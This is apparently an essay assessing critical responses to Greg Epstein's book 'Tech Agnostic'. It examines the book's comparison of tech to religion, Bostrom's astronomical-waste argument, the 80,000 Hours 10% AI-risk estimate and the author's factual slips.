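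The book is long partly because Epstein draws so many parallels between tech and religion, most of them of the same kind. Readers who accept his thesis after the introduction do not need them all, and another dozen are unlikely to persuade those who reject it. Readers who wanted a survey of the field were happier. The writer on digital habits called the book perhaps the best account so far of the people working towards a healthier life with devices.

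The complaints about Harvard are largely a matter of taste. One reader praised the book in February 2025 for not being "arrogant or narcissistic", and the European reader compared much of it to self-therapy but liked its intimate tone. Epstein's stories about himself also give his argument some support, since his own internet addiction is part of his evidence about tech's rituals.

Pinto makes a more serious version of the complaint. He argues that Harvard and MIT train many of the people Epstein criticises, and that Epstein may believe in reforming institutions because they have been good to him. The book contains some support for the first half of this. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports from it that 40% of technology entrepreneurs are graduates of Harvard, Stanford or both. (The figure probably refers to investors, since the investor Richard Kerby found that share among venture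 capitalists in 2018.)

Having a motive to believe something does not make the belief false, and Pinto grants that his point is no reason to dismiss the book. His example of Payton Croskey is more damaging. Croskey, a Princeton graduate whom Epstein cites with admiration, wants a "parallel location" where people who refuse to be watched can live freely. Pinto calls this secession rather than reformation. Epstein presents it as hopeful without asking what it implies for his own plan, which depends on people having no realistic way to opt out.

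Readers made opposing political criticisms of the book. In January 2025, one called the thesis interesting but found the book full of "woke" thinking, and was amused by the idea that tech humanists could counter the reckless advance of AI. The European reader thought Epstein "too much of a diplomat" to criticise anyone seriously. He agreed that people in tech hold religious views about the end of the world, but said these are fused with mostly libertarian politics. He thought the politics matter just as much and get less attention in the book. This is a useful correction, because a politician can oppose a libertarian programme in ways that would make little sense against a faith.

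The reader who missed the book's mention of Congo also wrongly accused Epstein of ignoring surveillance, which the chapter on Detroit discusses. But she had reason to find the treatment of mining thin. In the passage that Barbour quotes, Epstein writes of "lithium miners in the Congo". The country is known for its cobalt and had hardly any commercial lithium mining when the book came out.

### Humanists and Europeans

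Two of the European readers found the book very American. The Portuguese reader thought its view of religion made little sense to a European. The other, who has worked for humanist organisations, called Epstein's position as humanist chaplain and humanist rabbi "an odd concept". Perhaps the titles seemed odd to him, since Dutch and Belgian humanists have long provided counsellors in hospitals, prisons and armies but don't call them rabbis. Epstein's teacher, Sherwin Wine, was an atheist rabbi. In the excerpt, Epstein recalls Wine's favourite line about technology, which was that Wine had always said there was no God but had never said there wouldn't be one in the future.

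One reader was more interested in Epstein's secular humanist outlook than in the book's thesis, and considered reading *Good Without God* instead. Another, who has a master's degree in religious studies and had enjoyed that earlier book, was fascinated by the comparison between tech and religion but saw potential flaws in it. A third thought the case for tech as a religion was solid but felt that a late chapter turned into campaigning for humanism.

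*Good Without God* still shapes Epstein's reputation among secular Americans. Bruce Ledewitz (2026), in *What do "heathens" believe?*, a column for the secular site OnlySky, credits the book with presenting a positive humanism that was not hostile to traditional religion. Ledewitz also observes that Epstein promised in the subtitle to tell readers what a billion nonreligious people *do* believe, but never studied this and instead described what they could believe, and maybe should.

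*Tech Agnostic* has a similar gap about tech's users, and Pinto offers some newer evidence about them. He cites a 2025 New York Times report that tens of millions of people confess their secrets to spiritual chatbots, and he thinks this vindicates Epstein. The report shows that people now take religious needs to a machine. But a Christian who confides in a chatbot built to quote the Bible may still be worshipping the God of the Bible and using tech as a tool, as Epstein wants.

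## Responses from technologists and from the people the book criticises

Kirkus and Barbour asked whether tech is a religion, while technologists were more inclined to ask whether its predictions are true, which Epstein discusses much less. He treats predictions of trillions of digital people living among the stars as tech's heaven, and predictions of AI doom as its hell. He links both to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

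Epstein told Hendrix that heavens and hells are "motivational claims". People support theologies they would otherwise criticise because they are afraid to gamble their lives if such places might exist. Someone told that humanity is on a precipice, and that only the speaker can help, will be tempted to follow the speaker anywhere.

This seems a fair account of how threats work, but it applies equally to true ones. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die early is also making a motivational claim. What the speaker wants people to do also matters. Epstein told Publishers Weekly that people use the threat of damnation to fund their data centres, then immediately cited Nick Bostrom, who is a poor example.

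### What Bostrom wrote

The huge numbers of future people come from a calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. On these figures, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. His more cautious estimate, with no digital people and ten billion biological people around each star, was still more than ten trillion lives lost per second of delay. In his Next Big Idea Club summary, Epstein mentions "trillions" of lives for each year of delay, which greatly understates both estimates.

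His more serious mistake is about what follows from the numbers. In the summary he writes that, on this argument, people who don't pump billions into AI companies "might be committing genocide", a stronger word than the "murder" of his Publishers Weekly interview. Bostrom uses neither word. He sets out the case for haste and then tells utilitarians to reject it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction wastes all of them. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

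Bostrom discusses another view, which gives weight only to people who already exist or will exist anyway. Speed matters more on this view, because some of these people might live for an enormously long time if the technology arrived soon. But they must weigh that benefit against the risk of a disaster that kills everyone.

That is closer to the position of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that preventing life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder". Aza Raskin told Epstein that people in Silicon Valley use the term "invisible graveyard" for those who die because cancer drugs and self-driving cars come too late. Epstein writes that Andreessen "makes the same case" as Bostrom, but Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he thinks hold technology back, while Bostrom wants utilitarians to put reducing it first. Longtermists have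 mostly followed Bostrom. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than from doing it late.

Epstein could have made a better objection to Bostrom's actual conclusion. If reducing existential risk is priority "number one, two, three and four", as Bostrom wrote, little effort is left for addressing climate change or racism, which Epstein fears people will neglect. Many philosophers distrust arguments in which an astronomical number outweighs everything else. But Bostrom's argument gives nobody a reason to rush. Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that in most cases he wants "a willingness to go slower", and Bostrom's reasoning supports him where speed is dangerous.

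### The 10% figure

In the introduction to *Tech Agnostic*, Epstein writes that effective altruists and the billionaires who fund them believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next hundred years. He told Hendrix that the figure came from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation, and connected it with the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

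The figure has a real source, but Epstein makes it sound more certain and more dire than the source does. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published by 80,000 Hours in August 2022, Benjamin Hilton put the risk at "around 10%" over the next 100 years. He called this an overall guess, noting that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and that he was open to either being right. His estimate was for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction but also futures in which people survive and humanity suffers a permanent and severe loss of power. Ord's estimate, also about 10% over a century, is for existential catastrophe too.

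The hedging weakens the comparison with hell, because few people would go to church out of fear if the preacher put the chance of hell at about 10% and added that colleagues who said 0.5% might be right.

Hilton wanted some of his readers to change careers, which is a lot to ask. He estimated that only about 300 people were working directly on the problem, and that the world had spent around $50 million on it in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. But asking for more safety researchers is very different from asking for trillions of dollars' worth of data centres. The warnings also can't have started as marketing for the current boom, since 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* dates the organisation's own warnings to 2016.

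Epstein's argument would be stronger if applied to the AI companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that powerful AI was dangerous and that careful people should therefore be among those building it. Both companies went on to raise vast sums, and fear of what AI might do, the counterpart of hell in Epstein's comparison of tech to religion, helped pay for their data centres.

### Raskin and Barcay

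The most searching response from technologists came in Epstein's conversation with Raskin and Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful design. Raskin co-founded the center and invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a page never ends. He has since regretted the invention. Both men share most of Epstein's worries, so their objections are unlikely to come from loyalty to the industry.

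Epstein compared tech's promises to transform all life with those of deeply conservative sects. Barcay replied that this "doesn't mean that they're wrong". He worried that the builders might be right, and that talk of gods would then obscure the need to design the technology well. People who believe a god is coming will try to appease it instead of asking who decided how a company's product works.

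Raskin illustrated this with Blake Lemoine, the engineer who lost his job at Google after insisting its chatbot was sentient. Raskin thought this showed that chatbots can form relationships so powerful that people give up things they love for them. He also mentioned Sewell Setzer, a teenager who took his own life after falling in love with an AI companion, and said his organisation was helping with a lawsuit. A court in such a case has to ask what the company built and what it knew, and would learn little from asking whether users saw the chatbot as a god.

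Barcay's point is useful to Epstein because it gives people a reason to object to religious language about AI even if AI turns out to be as powerful as its makers hope. Epstein did not pursue it and moved on to rituals.

Epstein met more resistance there. Barcay said that his state of mind when using his phone "couldn't be more different" from contemplation. Epstein answered that people often pray and scroll for the same purpose, to dissociate. He argued that an ancient human who met a bear could fight it or run away, but modern people have to sit with their stress, and both activities let them escape it. Raskin remained unconvinced and called phone use a compulsion. He seems right, and he knows better than most people how designers produce one. Epstein's answer also reduces prayer to escape, which many people who pray would not recognise.

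Raskin did accept a weaker version of the analogy. He said people now rely on their feeds, as they once relied on religion, for a sense of what is meaningful and how to understand the world. The danger is that whoever builds a feed partly shapes how its users understand the world. This is a serious worry, though newspapers and television have had some of the same power.

Barcay later asked whether Epstein feared that people were getting carried away, or that they might be right and nobody was prepared. Epstein said he worried mainly that the grand story about the future distracts from present harms, such as data centres that use scarce water near Mexico City while farmers run short. He did not address the possibility that they might be right. After the interview, Raskin said he had found the conversation "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities" of the technology, and Barcay agreed.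 Raskin expected AI to change the world more than social media had, and thought people needed to distinguish the technology's grand scope from grandiose claims about it.

Epstein's evidence is mostly about grandiosity. He described "the drama of the gifted technologist", adapting the psychologist Alice Miller's idea that gifted children learn to feel worthless unless they are exceptional. *The Silicon Valley Religion* (Rushkoff, 2024), a friendly introduction to another podcast interview, opens with a quotation in which Epstein makes a similar point, inviting people to look at tech's "demigods" and ask whether they seem fulfilled. Perhaps they don't, but unhappy founders can still build machines that work.

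### Why the resemblance does not settle the matter

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic bomb test Trinity and later said it had reminded him of a line of Hindu scripture about Death, the destroyer of worlds. Anyone who dismissed the bomb in 1944 because it sounded like the Last Judgement would have been wrong. Religions have told stories about floods, plagues, the end of death and the end of the world, so almost any large enough prediction will resemble one of them.

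The resemblance can still help explain why people believe things on thin evidence. If people who fear death would tell stories about digital immortality whether or not it was coming, the popularity of those stories is not evidence for or against it. To judge whether it is coming, people have to look at the machines and at how earlier forecasts turned out.

Epstein concedes this in principle. He told Hendrix that he is "only an agnostic" about the tech religion because he doesn't know which of its prophecies will come true. He also cited Neil Postman's observation that planes fly and penicillin works, which is a large difference between technology and prayer. But he does not always keep to this position. He told Raskin and Barcay that talk of AI transforming everything belonged in the category of myth or religion because there was not enough evidence for it, when an agnostic should only have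 called it unproven.

A similar slip occurs in his conversation with Jon Krohn, the data scientist who hosts SuperDataScience. Krohn said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had convinced him that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, would probably arrive in his lifetime. He thought that machines far beyond that might understand the world in ways people couldn't follow, just as chimpanzees can't follow calculus. He admitted that he was "kind of" thinking of this as a religious event, because it was so hard to predict what would follow.

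Epstein compared this to a slow-moving rapture in which an all-seeing technology rewards the deserving. He acknowledged that he was paraphrasing very loosely. Krohn had hoped that AI would be good for most people and had said nothing about what they deserved. Epstein added that a long-term forecast based on evidence is "still a belief". Weather forecasts are also beliefs, and people reasonably trust some forecasters more than others.

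Krohn then said that AI would probably go on helping some people and harming others, as technology does now, and asked whether that made him a tech agnostic. Epstein replied that some of what Krohn said fit the description, which suggests that a person can expect superhuman machines and still be a tech agnostic if he is humble about it.

This kind of agnosticism works better for promises than for warnings. Someone who doubts that a cure for ageing is coming loses little by waiting, because they can still take it if it arrives. But proof that AI will kill everyone would come too late to help, so people who are unsure about that danger still have reason to investigate it and take precautions.

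Epstein could reply that this is Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Anyone can invent a terrible threat and use it to demand obedience. That is a good reason to ignore threats without evidence, but a risk of around 10% would be far too high to dismiss this way. Whether the risk is that high depends on facts about AI, not on the comparison with religion.

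### Technical detail

A Goodreads reader who gave up on the book in March 2026 complained of "a serious misunderstanding of cryptocurrency" and thought Epstein grouped fanatical crypto traders with people who worry about AI's threat to humanity. The reader did not explain the misunderstanding, so the complaint about cryptocurrency is hard to judge.

The complaint about grouping is at least half right. According to a Boston Globe passage on Penguin Random House's sales page, Epstein hopes to make readers sceptical of "magical claims" from people selling social media, AI or cryptocurrency. That is sensible advice to customers, but it is less accurate as a description of what people believe, because a crypto trader wants others to buy in, whereas someone who fears AI doom generally wants AI developers to stop or slow down. The two groups were linked mainly by a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, rather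 than by shared beliefs. He made his fortune in cryptocurrency and gave some of it to effective altruist causes, including work on AI risk. Epstein told Krohn that Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's Jesus, with the philosopher William MacAskill as Paul.

Epstein is careless about some other details. In the book's introduction, he describes people logging off at night after an overdose of "ultraviolet light", which screens barely emit. He told Krohn that effective altruists had bought a castle, which he believed was in Scotland, but the building was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Citing Lemoine, he also told Hendrix that Ray Kurzweil designed Google's Gemini to resurrect his own dead father. Kurzweil did have a chatbot made from his father's writings, but that was a separate project.

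These errors don't weaken Epstein's thesis, which is about culture. His account of Roko's Basilisk matters more, because he uses it to show what a particular group believes. In 2010 (Epstein says 2011), a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a benevolent future superintelligence that wants to exist as soon as possible so that it can do more good. To motivate people to build it, it would torture anyone who knew it might exist and did not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, removed the post and banned the subject, saying the discussion had psychologically harmed some readers.

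In the MIT Press excerpt, Epstein calls this the largest or most influential "belief community" built around fear of an artificial god, ahead even of Anthony Levandowski's registered church. He names nobody who belongs to it. The ban shows that the idea upset some people and that Yudkowsky thought it harmful to spread, but it does not show that they had formed a faith.

### The people the book criticises

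A web search found no posts about *Tech Agnostic* on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. The book's comparison of technology to religion may have been too familiar to need an answer, since people have mocked the singularity as a "rapture" for nerds since the 1990s.

Epstein talked to some of the people he criticises, including Kurzweil. Years earlier, he had invited the leaders of Harvard's effective altruism group to his office and asked about their beliefs. He found that at most one of them held any traditional religious belief, and he came to see the movement as a modern faith that relies on data to guide how people live and donate. That may be true of some effective altruists, but Hilton had little data on AI catastrophe and did not claim otherwise.

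Epstein told Hendrix that if tech people want him to stop calling tech a religion, they should stop acting so religiously. An effective altruist could admit to acting religiously and still ask what is wrong with the argument about AI risk.

### Since 2024

When the book came out, The Ink introduced it by citing the "continuing failure of large language models in real-world applications". That description quickly became outdated. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects, but agents have improved greatly since then.

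Raskin and Barcay's complaint that Epstein was too dismissive of AI's capabilities therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024. But Sam Altman, as Krohn mentioned, expected artificial general intelligence in 2025, and the best agents that year still failed at nearly all of these projects. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still open and can be checked fairly soon, although Epstein told Hendrix that Kurzweil's predictions always stay just far enough away that nobody can check them.

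Progress in AI does not show whether tech is a religion. People can be devoted to a prediction that comes true, and AI that does freelance work well may leave many freelancers poorer instead of bringing the abundance Altman promised. The spiritual chatbots that Pinto cites may be a sign that the devotion is growing. But Epstein's suggestion that the grand predictions are mainly a distraction holds up poorly now, because some of the present problems he wanted people to attend to, such as job losses, depend on how far those predictions come true.
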